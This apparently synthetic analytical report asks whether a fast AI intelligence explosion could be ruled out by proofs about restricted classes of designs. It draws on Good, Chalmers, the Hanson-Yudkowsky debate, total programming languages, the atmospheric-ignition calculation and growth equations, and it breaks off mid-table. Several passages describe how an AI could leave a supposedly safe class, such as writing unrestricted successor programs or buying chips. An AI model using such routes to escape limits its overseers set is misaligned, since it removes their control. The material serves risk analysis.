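# Can a rapid intelligence explosion be ruled out by studying a restricted class of AI designs?

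## The hypothesis of sudden self-improvement

An intelligence explosion is an accelerating rise in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself or builds a successor, and the result is better at making further improvements. Some AI researchers and philosophers expect this process to take machines from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months or even days. Others expect AI to keep improving the way most technologies have, through small contributions from many people and firms. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe the classic version as a loop in which AI writes better software, that software makes AI more capable, and the more capable AI writes better software again.

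### Good's argument

The best-known early statement comes from the statistician I. J. Good, then at Trinity College, Oxford. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (the volume carries a 1965 copyright, so citations differ on the year), opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His argument is short enough to set out in full:

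1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth needs a further premise. A machine that can design a better machine might design one that is only slightly better, and the next improvement might be harder. The missing premise is that any gain in a machine's intelligence makes it better, by a similar proportion, at designing intelligent machines. The philosopher David Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis, and *Why AI may not foom*, a post on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, discusses it. Chalmers also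 described how the thesis could fail. Suppose a 10 percent gain in intelligence yields only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine in this endless series designs a better one, but the total gain is only about 21 percent.

Good made his forecast conditional on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He also guessed, in *Speculations*, that the first ultraintelligent machine would rely on something like neural circuitry, and that machines would then design later ones on principles he could not guess. If he was right, it is harder to draw conclusions from studying a fixed family of designs, because machines in the family may build something outside it.

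### Seed AI, and a rise inside one project

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed Good's argument by describing a particular kind of machine, which he named "seed AI". The LessWrong wiki's entry *Seed AI* defines it as a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human intervention. The seed can start out quite stupid. In Yudkowsky's account, it first works on small parts of itself, using clear measures of success that its programmers supply, and takes on larger parts as its understanding grows.

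Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, a post to the Extropians mailing list, compared AI self-improvement to a reaction that either sustains itself or doesn't. Each gain in intelligence makes the AI more efficient at improving itself. If the extra efficiency is enough to produce the next gain, the AI improves rapidly. If not, it stops improving until its programmers improve it or it gets more computing power. He therefore expected "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks", with slow progress only where people drove it. This would be less smooth than the word "explosion" suggests, and he said he was not certain of it.

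By 2008 he had condensed the forecast to "a fast, local increase in capability", a phrase that the sceptical essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* quotes. "Local" means that the increase happens inside one project, perhaps inside one machine, which then pulls ahead of everyone else. This is separate from speed, because the whole world economy could accelerate sharply with no project in front, or one project could pull ahead over decades.

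### Three claims that often run together

Much of the writing on the subject conflates three claims: that AI will help to improve AI, that the help will compound, and that the compounding will be sudden. It often treats evidence for one as evidence for all three.

The claim that AI helps to improve AI is the easiest to establish. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, mentions researchers who in 2016 used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks. But this help compounds only if an improvement makes the next one larger or quicker to find. For example, an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can be run on its own code. It gets faster and then stops improving, because a faster compiler is no better at finding improvements.

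Even exponential growth in intelligence can be slow. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, works out two cases. If intelligence grew by 2 percent a year, compounded, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. If it doubled every two years, the same increase would take twenty. A thousandfold increase in twenty years would transform the world, but it would not be a sudden takeoff. For the increase to take only months, the growth rate would have to be very high or keep rising, and the equations that distinguish these two cases need separate treatment.

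Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machine intelligence may approach the human level, and questions only the growth assumptions. That seems the right focus, because someone can believe that AI will soon do excellent research and still deny that an intelligence explosion will follow.

### How fast is fast

"Takeoff" usually means the passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI, and writers disagree about how short a fast one must be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, counted minutes, hours or days as fast, and months or years as moderate. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 of "weeks or less", in a passage quoted by Luuk (2026) in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. The LessWrong wiki's entry *AI Takeoff* lets a "hard takeoff" last anything from minutes to months. This report uses "fast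 takeoff" to mean a passage of days to months, which has also been called "hard takeoff" and "foom", both older names. The upper limit is set at months so that a proof ruling out fast takeoff would also cover one that takes days, although this makes the proof harder.

The level of intelligence that the explosion must reach is vaguer, and Thorstad collects some proposals. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel asked for general intelligence two to three orders of magnitude above the human level, which presupposes a scale of intelligence that nobody has. Chalmers considered a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

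Speed matters because it determines how much time people have to notice and correct a mistake. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts slow and fast takeoff. In a slow takeoff, people need not get everything right ahead of time, although governments and companies will compete and muddle through as usual, with nobody in control of the whole. A fast takeoff comes with little warning, so the theory for making an AI safe has to be complete beforehand, and the AI's builders have no chance to test it first on a system that powerful. A convincing demonstration that fast takeoff cannot happen would therefore be valuable, because safety researchers would then know they can learn by trial and error, but a mistaken demonstration would be worse than none.

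One of Yudkowsky's arguments that self-improvement could take only days, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), is that human timescales have no special standing. A 2-gigahertz processor performs 10^15 sequential steps in under a week but needs more than a century for 10^19. If we have no idea how many steps a self-improving AI needs, he argued, the number is unlikely to fall in the narrow range between those two, so the AI probably takes either less than a week or more than a century. He called this "a pretty naive version of the timescale story", and it is naive, because it assumes that only the speed of the AI's own thinking limits its progress. If each round of improvement also has to wait for a training run or a laboratory experiment, progress also depends on how long those take, and human timescales become relevant again.

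Luuk makes this objection with a simulation of agents that search for useful hypotheses and spend a fixed amount of time on each test. An ideal agent, which always picks the best available hypothesis, finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were quick and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. Most of that gap comes from the assumed length of a test, so the simulation illustrates the objection more than it supports it. It also doesn't show how much of AI research, which happens largely on computers, resembles the slow case.

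### The debate of 2008

The two positions people still take on sudden self-improvement date from an exchange of blog posts in late 2008 between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which improves a set of tools, uses the better tools to improve them again, keeps the gains to itself, and eventually takes over most industries in a sudden expansion. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who wanted tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of makers and users, and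 he saw no reason why a lone AI would be an exception. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools never improved the human brains that were designing them. In his reading of history, natural selection shaped animals while hardly changing how natural selection works, and people advanced science while their brains stayed the same. He argued that an AI able to rewrite the machinery it uses for rewriting itself would differ from both, and that its progress would be either flat or explosive, depending on whether it started above a threshold.

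Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed more about how local the gains would be than about how fast they would come. Extrapolating from sudden speedups in past growth, Hanson guessed that the next great innovation might leave the economy doubling every week to month, with the gains spread across the whole economy. They also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson trusted concepts that growth economists had tested for decades, but Yudkowsky replied that those economists had only ever studied humans. Neither persuaded the other much, because both were extrapolating to a kind of machine that did not exist and each had chosen the part of the past that suited his case.

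### Design space and the proposal

One way to move past competing analogies is to discuss particular kinds of AI instead of "AI" in general. Design space is the set of all AI systems that anyone could build, including their architecture, training method, tools and resources. It contains programs that can rewrite all of their own code, chess engines, and language models that can only answer questions. There is no obvious reason to expect all of these to behave alike under self-improvement.

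People on both sides have partly recognised that an explosion depends on the AI's design. In the LessWrong discussion titled *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion*, one commenter considers an AI whose only task is to compute digits of pi, and doubts that it would want to take over the universe to compute them faster. The commenter thinks most designs with simple goals would just carry on with their tasks. That may be true, but it does little to rule out an explosion, because a single design capable of one would be enough if somebody built it. Yudkowsky's own theory also includes cases without an explosion. An AI below his threshold would achieve little by trying to improve itself, "like telling a chimpanzee to rewrite its own brain". He was also willing to believe that an invention with only a slight effect on thinking, such as a series of drugs worth five IQ points each, would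 moderately speed up economic growth without changing its basic pattern. So even on the theory most favourable to an explosion, whether one happens depends on what the design can change about itself.

Researchers could start with a part of design space where the question is still manageable and try to prove that no intelligence explosion can happen there. They could then check whether the result extends to neighbouring designs and to the ones that developers actually want to build. Mathematicians do something similar when they prove a special case of a conjecture and then look for assumptions they can drop.

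The proposal has no canonical statement or recognised author, but related ideas appear in posts from the same circle of forums. *Why AI may not foom* suggests that people might assume a hard takeoff is impossible and work on making a soft one safe, which assumes what the proposal is meant to show. The closest to the proposal is *Bounded AI might be viable*, which describes a space with one dimension for each capability and a "Goldilocks zone" where systems can do enough to be valuable but lack the combinations of capabilities that create catastrophic risk. The proposal needs a boundary based on what a system can turn into, including through the successors it builds, which is harder to draw than that post's boundary based on what a system can do.

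Restricting AI to a fixed stock of hardware, the most natural candidate for a safe class of designs, may slow self-improvement but does not by itself rule out an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines this case and treats an explosion as a real possibility, with better software alone sustaining the loop of self-improvement. The sceptics it describes expect the need to develop and manufacture chips to stall progress.

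As of late 2026, AI systems write much of the code at the leading AI laboratories and carry out some of their research, while people still choose the questions and direct the work. AI can clearly help to improve AI, but people still disagree about whether that help will compound into a sudden intelligence explosion. In an August 2026 analysis for Forethought, Ord finds that an explosion is possible only under certain conditions.

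## What a proof about a restricted class would have to show

A class of machines is non-explosive if neither its members nor anything they build can produce a fast takeoff. Proving this about a class is useful only if people worry about the machines in it. Pocket calculators are easy to recognise and certainly non-explosive, and none has ever designed a better calculator, but nobody was worried that they would set off an intelligence explosion.

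A proof about a restricted class has the form "no design in class C produces a fast takeoff". It rules out a fast takeoff from the AIs people actually build only if those AIs, and everything they go on to build, belong to C.

People who expect an explosion have the logically easier task, because they need only one class of designs that could produce it, whereas a sceptic has to deal with every design that someone might build. Good's argument depends on the proportionality thesis, which might well fail for some kinds of AI. Chalmers (2010) replies in *The Singularity* that the thesis only has to hold for systems with some property φ, as long as people can build a greater-than-human system with φ and a system with φ can always produce a more intelligent one with φ. These systems are also a restricted class, and they have to pass φ on to what they build, just as members of a safe class would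 have to pass on their safety.

### Four conditions

If four conditions hold (membership, closure, usefulness and coverage), then a proof that a restricted class of AI designs does not explode also shows that no intelligence explosion will happen. This four-part division is original to this report.

One requirement, membership, is that we can tell which designs are in the class. Suppose someone proves that an AI that does not understand its own source code can never improve itself quickly. A network trained on large amounts of code might have acquired this understanding without its developers noticing. Without a test for that understanding, nobody would know which systems the proof covers.

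Closure means that whatever members of the class build is also in the class. A class of AIs that cannot change their own code fails this condition if a member can write and run a new program that lacks this restriction. Combining members can also break closure. If the class consists of systems below a certain size, a thousand of them working together may amount to a system above that size.

With closure, a result proved for one generation can carry over to all later ones, as in mathematical induction. But the result has to limit the total gain or the pace of improvement, and a limit on the gain per generation does neither. For example, a proof might show that no system in the class can build a successor more than 10 percent better than itself, on whatever scale of ability is chosen. If a generation takes an hour, a 30-day month contains 720 of them, and 720 gains of 10 percent could multiply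 ability by a number with thirty digits.

Usefulness means that members of the class are capable enough to be worth using. Chess engines would probably pass the tests of membership and closure, but they can't work as research assistants, so people who want a research assistant will build something else.

Coverage means that the result bears on the designs that will be built. A result about a useful class of designs can still lack coverage. If someone proved that AI systems made of hand-written logical rules cannot undergo an intelligence explosion, and showed that such systems could do excellent work, laboratories would still be training neural networks. The proof alone would not settle whether they had good reason to switch.

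The conditions are hard to meet together, because narrowing the class makes it easier to prove things about its members but less likely that anyone will want to limit themselves to those designs.

### Why there is no general test

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that if a property concerns only what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. This is a strong reason to doubt that one program could determine, from the code of any AI, whether that AI is explosive. If such a program existed, nobody would need to study restricted classes.

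Even very short programs can be too hard for us to analyze. One such program takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Nobody knows whether it stops for every starting number.

Rice's proof, applied to explosive programs, starts by supposing that we have a perfect detector of such programs and one explosive program, X. For any other program A, we could write a new program that runs A in isolation until it finishes, discards the result and then starts X. The new program is explosive if A eventually halts and harmless if A runs forever. We could therefore use the detector to determine whether any program A halts, which would solve the halting problem, and no algorithm can do that.

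Rice's theorem applies only loosely to real AI. It covers only the function a program computes, while whether an AI undergoes an intelligence explosion also depends on its hardware and surroundings. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory and time. Suppose we want to know whether a program on one particular computer, cut off from everything else, will produce a far superhuman successor within a year. We could in principle find out by running it for a year and watching, but this would be a poor safety test because it would detect the successor only after it existed.

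The theorem still allows a checker that makes mistakes in only one direction, rejecting every program it cannot verify, including many harmless ones. Engineers can also write programs in a restricted form that guarantees the property. A class of programs can therefore have a property by construction even though no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program has it.

### A language in which every program halts

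Computer scientists have done this for halting. The computer scientist David Turner proposed one such language as a teaching tool, and Turner (1995), in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, gives three rules that keep endless computation out:

1. Every built-in operation must give an answer for every input. Even 0/0 has a value, which Turner sets at 0.
2. A data type may not contain functions that take that same type as their input, because such types would let endless computation back in.
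3. A function may call itself only on a component of the input it received. To compute the factorial of 5, a function may call itself on 4, then on 3, and so on down to 0.

A compiler can enforce the third rule by reading the program's text, so there is no doubt about which programs belong to the class. Each call works on a smaller piece of data than the last, and finite data cannot keep shrinking forever, so the program halts.

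Turner estimated that around 80 percent of the algorithms programmers ordinarily write already have the form the language requires, and many of the others can be rewritten to fit. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, breaks the third rule, but the related Treesort obeys it and performs exactly the same comparisons. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers is awkward to express in the language. If we can compute a bound on an algorithm's running time, we can crudely make the algorithm fit by giving the program a counter that starts at the bound and counts down.

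However, the guarantee is only that programs halt, not that they halt soon. The language can express Ackermann's function, which grows so fast that computing it for quite small inputs would take longer than the age of the universe. The guarantee is therefore no protection against slow programs. A proof about AI could fail in the same way if it ruled out infinite improvement when people were worried about very large improvement in a month.

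The guarantee means that the language cannot express its own interpreter, a program that takes the code of any program in the language, together with an input, and returns that program's result on that input. Ding and Zhang (2024) review the standard argument in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*. Suppose the language did contain an interpreter u, so that u(f, x) is the result of running the program with code f on input x. Define a new program p by p(x) = u(x, x) + 1. This program always halts because u does, and it is simple enough to write in the language, so it has a code, c. By definition, running p on c gives u(c, c) + 1. But u(c, c) is the result of running p on c, so p(c) = p(c) + 1, which is impossible.

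Turner thought programmers could accept this. A slightly stronger language in which every program also halts can express the interpreter for the first, and a still stronger language can express the interpreter for the second. A programmer can also write a compiler for the language in the language itself, since a compiler translates programs without running them.

The loss seems more serious for a self-improving AI, because it would test the successors it designs. An AI confined to this language cannot contain a general interpreter for programs in that language. It can still use a counter to run them for a fixed number of steps, which may be all the testing it needs. The compiler is a larger worry. An AI that can write out programs as text can write them in a language that allows endless loops, and still halt on schedule itself. The guarantee doesn't cover what people do with the AI's output,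 so the successors are sure to stay in the class only if the machine that receives the text refuses to run anything written in another language.

Even the theorem about interpreters depends on how "self-interpreter" is defined. Computer scientists had long believed that a language in which every program halts can't have a self-interpreter, until Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg built one in 2016 for such a language, F-omega. Their interpreter works on a special encoding that keeps track of each program's type, and the rules about types can block the step in which p runs on its own code. Andrej Bauer (2016), in *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, then showed that practically any always-halting language with numbers and pairs has a self-interpreter by their definition. He admitted that he had abused the definition and asked for a better one. Ding and Zhang showed that F-omega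 has no self-interpreter if the interpreter must accept any program text and check the types itself, as interpreters in practice do.

These results are all correct because they use different definitions of "interpreter". If specialists can disagree about that word, a proof that some class of AI "cannot improve itself" will need to define its terms very carefully.

Turner described language designers as choosing between security and universality, and pointed out that they chose universality at the very beginning of computing. A language cannot have both. Turner (2006) explains in *Church's Thesis and Functional Programming* that, by the halting theorem, a system with the unboundedness needed for full computational power must also allow programs that never stop. Nobody has proved a similar trade-off between usefulness and safety from an intelligence explosion, but finding one would not be surprising.

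### Methods that nobody can extend

Chalmers's paper also suggests a restricted class of AI, although he was not looking for one. He wanted to show that AI at the human level would soon lead to AI above it, and his argument turns on how people build the AI. He calls a method extendible if it can easily be improved, yielding more intelligent systems. The argument then runs:

1. If there is human-level AI, an extendible method will have produced it.
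2. If an extendible method produced it, people will soon be able to extend the method.
3. Extending the method will yield an AI more intelligent than any human.

The last two steps follow from the definition, so the argument depends on the first. The argument only gets us just past the human level, and Chalmers relies on the proportionality thesis to get from there to an explosion. He says years would not be unreasonable for each "soon", but he allows decades, so someone could accept the whole argument and still not expect a fast takeoff.

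Chalmers's argument also suggests that AI produced by non-extendible methods, which can't easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems, could be a safe class. One of his examples is biological reproduction, which reliably creates human-level intelligence but offers no obvious way to do better. A more relevant example is brain emulation, which simulates a brain in enough detail to reproduce its behavior. Beyond a certain point, simulating someone's brain more accurately does not make the emulation more intelligent.

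Brain emulation easily satisfies the usefulness condition, since a working emulation of a good scientist would be a good scientist. It fails the closure condition because, even if the emulation method never improved, emulated researchers could still invent a method that does. Chalmers says that people could run emulations on faster hardware or in large clusters, modify them, and use them to learn how thinking works, all of which would help find an extendible method. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain would do a year of thinking in under nine hours.

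It is hard to tell whether an evolved AI belongs to the restricted class. Chalmers expects that if artificial evolution produced a human-level AI, people would soon find a better evolutionary algorithm or just let the process run for longer. He says the same of machine learning. This is plausible, but whether a method "can easily be improved" depends on how future attempts to improve it will go, and we cannot determine that by inspecting the design. An evolved system might be at a local maximum, where every small change makes it worse, a possibility Chalmers mentions without thinking it very likely. We would find out only by trying to extend the method, which a developer worried about an explosion would want to avoid.

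A theorem about non-extendible methods would also fail to cover the leading AI systems. Those systems come from machine learning, which their developers have extended many times.

### The bomb and the atmosphere

Manhattan Project scientists considered a possible runaway process, did the calculation and went ahead. Some worried that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and that the energy from that fusion might then heat the neighbouring air, and so on through the whole atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the argument against this in 1946, a year after the first test. The wartime reasoning was probably similar.

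The physicists compared how fast a newly heated region of air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy, since the reaction can spread only if the gain is faster. Most of the loss comes from hot electrons, which give off radiation that escapes because air is transparent. Where the physicists lacked data, they chose the more dangerous value. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they assumed that every collision caused a reaction, which gave a cross-section of about 2 barns (a barn is a unit of area for such collisions). Measured cross-sections for neutrons and alpha particles striking nitrogen peaked at only about an eighth of a barn. Even on these pessimistic assumptions, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin fell to a low single-digit factor at the highest temperatures, but reaching those would take bombs far bigger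 than any then under consideration, and a further kind of energy loss would set in.

The physicists also considered something like closure. Fusion of nitrogen produces other particles, which might react with fresh nitrogen and keep the process going where the original reaction could not. They estimated this contribution and found it too small to matter.

Physicists could set such a bound because there was a limit to how bad the worst case could be. They knew what air consists of, so they could go through the possible reactions one by one. The masses of the nuclei determine how much energy each reaction can release, and the size of the nuclei suggests a ceiling on how often they will react. Gains and losses are both measured in units of energy, so the physicists could subtract one from the other. Heating nitrogen also does not turn it into a more flammable gas.

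Nobody has a list of the AI algorithms still to be found, or an upper limit on how much any one of them could add to capability. There is also no agreed unit for measuring that gain. The most awkward problem is that an AI that does research is itself looking for algorithms missing from the list.

Because physicists understood the mechanism, they could calculate what it would take to ignite a planet. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that the oceans could sustain a fusion reaction if they held twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they do and a 20-million-megaton bomb started it. Those figures give a fair idea of our margin of safety. Nobody can give a comparable figure for how far today's AI systems are from one that could undergo an intelligence explosion.

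Jacob Cannell, an engineer who thinks a fast takeoff "possible but unlikely", points out in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that the wartime physicists had a particular device to analyse, whereas people who expect AI to "foom" have never produced a technical proposal whose risk anyone could evaluate. He concedes that this is too much to ask, since a correct proposal might show someone how to build such an AI. He would rather test AI in simulation, as weapons designers now do with bombs, and calls this his main hope for making new AI safe. But a simulated bomb test relies on equations that physicists already trust, while an AI in a simulated world is still the actual AI. Watching it there gives us observations of that one system, with no bound on what others might do.

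Cannell attempts a bound of his own, the nearest thing here to the physicists' calculation. He assumes that every round of self-improvement requires training a new system from scratch, and that each new level of ability takes ten times as much computation as the last. He also assumes the AI has every high-end chip in the world, which he estimates at under a million, enough for about 10^26 operations a day. If training a human-level AI takes 10^26 operations, the next level needs 10^27, which would take ten days, slightly too long to fit in a week. If it takes only 10^24, he thinks the AI might climb three levels in a week, although by his own figures it would climb only two.

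Like the nitrogen calculation, this is a worst-case estimate based on numbers that can be disputed. Cannell acknowledges that the bound loosens as the world's stock of chips grows. The assumption about training is a more basic problem. The calculation does not apply to an AI that can become much more capable through better tools, or by changing a trained system instead of starting again.

### What "excluded" can mean

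A programming language in which every program halts rules out endless programs more strongly than physics rules out the atmosphere catching fire. Physics, in turn, is a stronger reason to rule something out than the fact that it has never happened before. We should distinguish these three senses because people use the same word for all of them.

If a proof's assumptions are true, its conclusion must be true. Any doubt must therefore be about whether the assumptions hold or whether the theorem is about what people fear. For example, a faulty compiler could let an endless program through even though Turner's reasoning is correct. The same caution applies to proofs about particular idealised agents, whose assumptions are much further from any real machine.

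Cannell appeals to an empirical regularity, a pattern that has held in the cases observed so far, when he argues that each year without a fast takeoff is further evidence that it cannot happen. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Yudkowsky's threshold theory also predicts many years without a fast takeoff before any AI reaches the threshold. Distinguishing the two views requires observations on which they differ, such as whether progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research.

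The physicists' result was a safety margin, a gap between the worst plausible estimate and the point at which disaster begins. A margin protects against numerical errors smaller than itself, but not against a mechanism that nobody thought of. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller knew this, and ended by allowing a distant possibility that the atmosphere might burn in some less simple way and asking for further work. Before an underwater bomb test in 1946, the Nobel laureate physicist Percy Bridgman raised the same difficulty, doubting that even the best human intellect has enough imagination to foresee what might happen far into new territory.

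An argument that some class of AI is non-explosive will probably have to combine proof, calculation and past experience. A developer might prove that a system cannot start other programs, calculate that the computing power it could obtain is far below what an explosion would require, and infer from past experience that better algorithms will arrive slowly. If the argument needs all three steps, nobody should be more confident in the conclusion than in the weakest step, even if another step is proven.

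## When self-improvement accelerates and when it fades

Self-improvement can fade through shrinking gains, as in Chalmers's series of 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5. A short equation describes both this case and explosive growth, and the size of one number in it determines which occurs.

### One equation, three kinds of growth

Let I be an AI's capability on some scale, and suppose that the rate at which it improves depends only on how capable it already is:

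dI/dt = k × I^p

The constant k scales the rate of improvement, and the exponent p determines how strongly that rate depends on the AI's current capability. When p is 1, an AI that is twice as capable improves twice as fast. When p is 0.5, it improves about 1.4 times as fast, and when p is 1.5, about 2.8 times.

Integrating gives, for any p other than 1,

I^(1−p) = I₀^(1−p) + (1−p) × k × t

where I₀ is the capability at the start. With I₀ = 1 and k = 1 per year, this becomes I = (1 + t/2)^2 for p = 0.5 and I = 1/(1 − t/2)^2 for p = 1.5. The borderline case, p = 1, is ordinary exponential growth, I = e^t.

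| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 1.99 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

The third curve has a finite-time singularity, meaning that in the equation it reaches infinity in a finite time. For any p above 1, this takes I₀^(1−p) / (k(p−1)) years.

Each doubling of capability takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before it. At p = 0.5, that is 41 percent longer, though capability still rises without limit. At p = 1.5, it is 29 percent shorter, and infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

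Near the border, small differences in p have little effect on capability at first and an enormous effect later. After 1.8 years, capability is 5.2, 6.0 and 7.3 for p = 0.9, 1 and 1.1. After ten years, it is about 1,000, 22,000 and infinity.

### The returns parameter

Economists who model AI research usually get the exponent from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces technology. Leaving out a constant, it is

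dA/dt = A^φ × L^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing, and L is research labour. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling research labour raises output by only 41 percent. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect later ones, and a φ below 1 means each further percentage gain is harder than the last.

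With a fixed number of human researchers, a φ below 1 rules out even exponential growth. AI changes this because better software supplies more labour. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A, where C is the stock of chips. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = C^λ × A^(φ+λ)

With C fixed, this is the earlier equation with p = φ + λ. The growth rate rises over time if φ + λ is greater than 1, which for φ below 1 is the same as

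r = λ/(1−φ) > 1

This r is the returns parameter, the number of times software efficiency, A, doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If research labour grows at a steady rate g, cumulative research input eventually grows at g too, and Jones's equation makes A grow at λ/(1−φ) times g. So A doubles r times in the time cumulative input takes to double once.

p and r cross 1 together, because p − 1 = (1−φ)(r−1), but r alone doesn't determine when the singularity comes. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.75, r is 1.5 and p is 1.25. With φ = 0.8 and λ = 0.3, r is again 1.5 but p is only 1.1. If the AI starts at 1 and improves at the same initial pace in both cases, the singularity arrives in year 4 in the first case and year 10 in the second.

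*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that the empirical work built on Jones's model has so far used flawed data and models. There is also a gap between the model and its usual name. In his August 2026 paper, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord points out that A measures efficiency, so the equation describes a "labour explosion", with ever more AI researchers of the same ability. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. (Readers who turn to his paper should know that his r is the exponent p.)

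### A disagreement about diminishing returns

In the blog post *Takeoff Speed*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaron Roth drew a sceptical conclusion from a similar model. He assumed that research accumulates at a rate proportional to the AI's intelligence, and that intelligence is a function f of accumulated research. If f is linear, intelligence grows exponentially. If f is the two-thirds power, intelligence grows in proportion to the square of time, and if it is the square root, intelligence grows linearly. When f was a logarithm, intelligence was still below 17 after a million steps.

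Any power below 1 gives growth slower than exponential. Roth concluded that an intelligence explosion depends on AI design being one of the rare tasks with no diminishing returns, which he thought unlikely. His power is the returns parameter r for the case λ = 1, where p = 2 − 1/r, so the two-thirds power gives p = 0.5.

Roth's mathematics is right, but a commenter on the post objected to his use of a linear f as the case without diminishing returns. When f is linear, each trick adds a fixed amount to the AI's intelligence. The commenter thought it more natural, and more common in practice, for a trick to add a fixed percentage, say 10 percent. If such tricks all take the same effort to find, intelligence is an exponential function of accumulated research, and p is 2.

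Roth was examining a story of this form, from the blogger Scott Alexander, who imagines an AI that starts out making forty breakthroughs a year, each of which makes it 10 percent faster. The first breakthrough takes about nine days, and each later one takes 1/1.1 times as long as the one before. The total time never exceeds about 100 days, however many breakthroughs there are. Alexander calls the process exponential, but it is faster than that, because the AI's speed would grow without limit within about 100 days. If each breakthrough instead added 10 percent of the original speed, as in Roth's linear case, the AI would be only about three times as fast after 100 days.

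Roth conceded that linear feedback is more plausible if breakthroughs multiply, which he called "a simple point that I hadn't thought about". But it is also generous to assume that every trick takes equal effort. If each trick makes the AI 10 percent faster but takes 20 percent more research to find than the last, the intervals between tricks get longer and the process fades. If each takes only 5 percent more research, the intervals shrink and their sum is finite. Both sides can therefore accept that AI research gets harder and still disagree about whether the AI improves quickly enough to outpace the difficulty. The commenter argued that it might, because semiconductor output had grown faster than research investment, though this is weak evidence about software.

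The same commenter noticed that Roth's model holds the number of computers fixed. In a standard growth model, output pays for both research and new machines. Any positive power in Roth's f, however small, then produces a singularity, although building the machines might stretch the process from weeks to years. If a restricted class defined by fixed hardware includes an AI that can earn money and order chips, the class fails the closure condition, and the threshold it has to cross becomes much lower.

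### Faster than exponential, with no asymptote

In the equation with I^p, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of using a power. Suppose instead that the rate of improvement is any positive function f(I). Climbing a small distance dI takes dI/f(I) of time, so the time needed to climb from I₀ to infinity is

T = ∫ dI/f(I), taken from I₀ to infinity

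If the integral is finite, growth has a singularity, and if it is infinite, it doesn't.

Suppose capability I grows at the rate f(I) = I × log I, where log is the natural logarithm. This rate grows faster than I, so the percentage growth rate keeps rising. The time needed to reach a given capability is the integral of 1/(I log I), which is log log I plus a constant. That time goes to infinity as I does, though very slowly, so capability grows as an exponential of an exponential but never becomes infinite. If it starts at 2.7 and time is in years, it is about 15 after one year, 1,600 after two and 500 million after three.

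Such an equation could arise if I is the number of AI researchers and they learn a little from each other, so that each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of their number. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had already suggested this form as more plausible than a power above 1, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But I log I lies in the narrow range between I and I^1.001, and any extra difficulty in finding ideas could push growth out of that range. Ord says he would have treated the possibility as a footnote if he had not gone on to consider how long each round of improvement takes.

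### Generation time

In a differential equation, every gain starts helping at once, however small. Real feedback has a delay. A microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker picks up each increase in volume about a tenth of a second late, so the howl rises in steps. For AI, the delay is the time one round of improvement takes, called the generation time, which may be months or years if the round includes designing and training a new system.

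If every generation takes the same amount of time, there can be no singularity, meaning growth that becomes infinite at a definite date. Only finitely many generations can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, however fast the gains grow. A singularity would require infinitely many generations to finish before that date, so generation time would have to fall towards zero.

Two hypothetical sequences both start with a capability of 2 and a first generation lasting two years. In the first, every generation lasts two years and squares the capability. In the second, each generation adds only 1 to the capability but takes half as long as the last.

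| Generation | Fixed time: finished in year | Capability | Halving time: finished in year | Capability |
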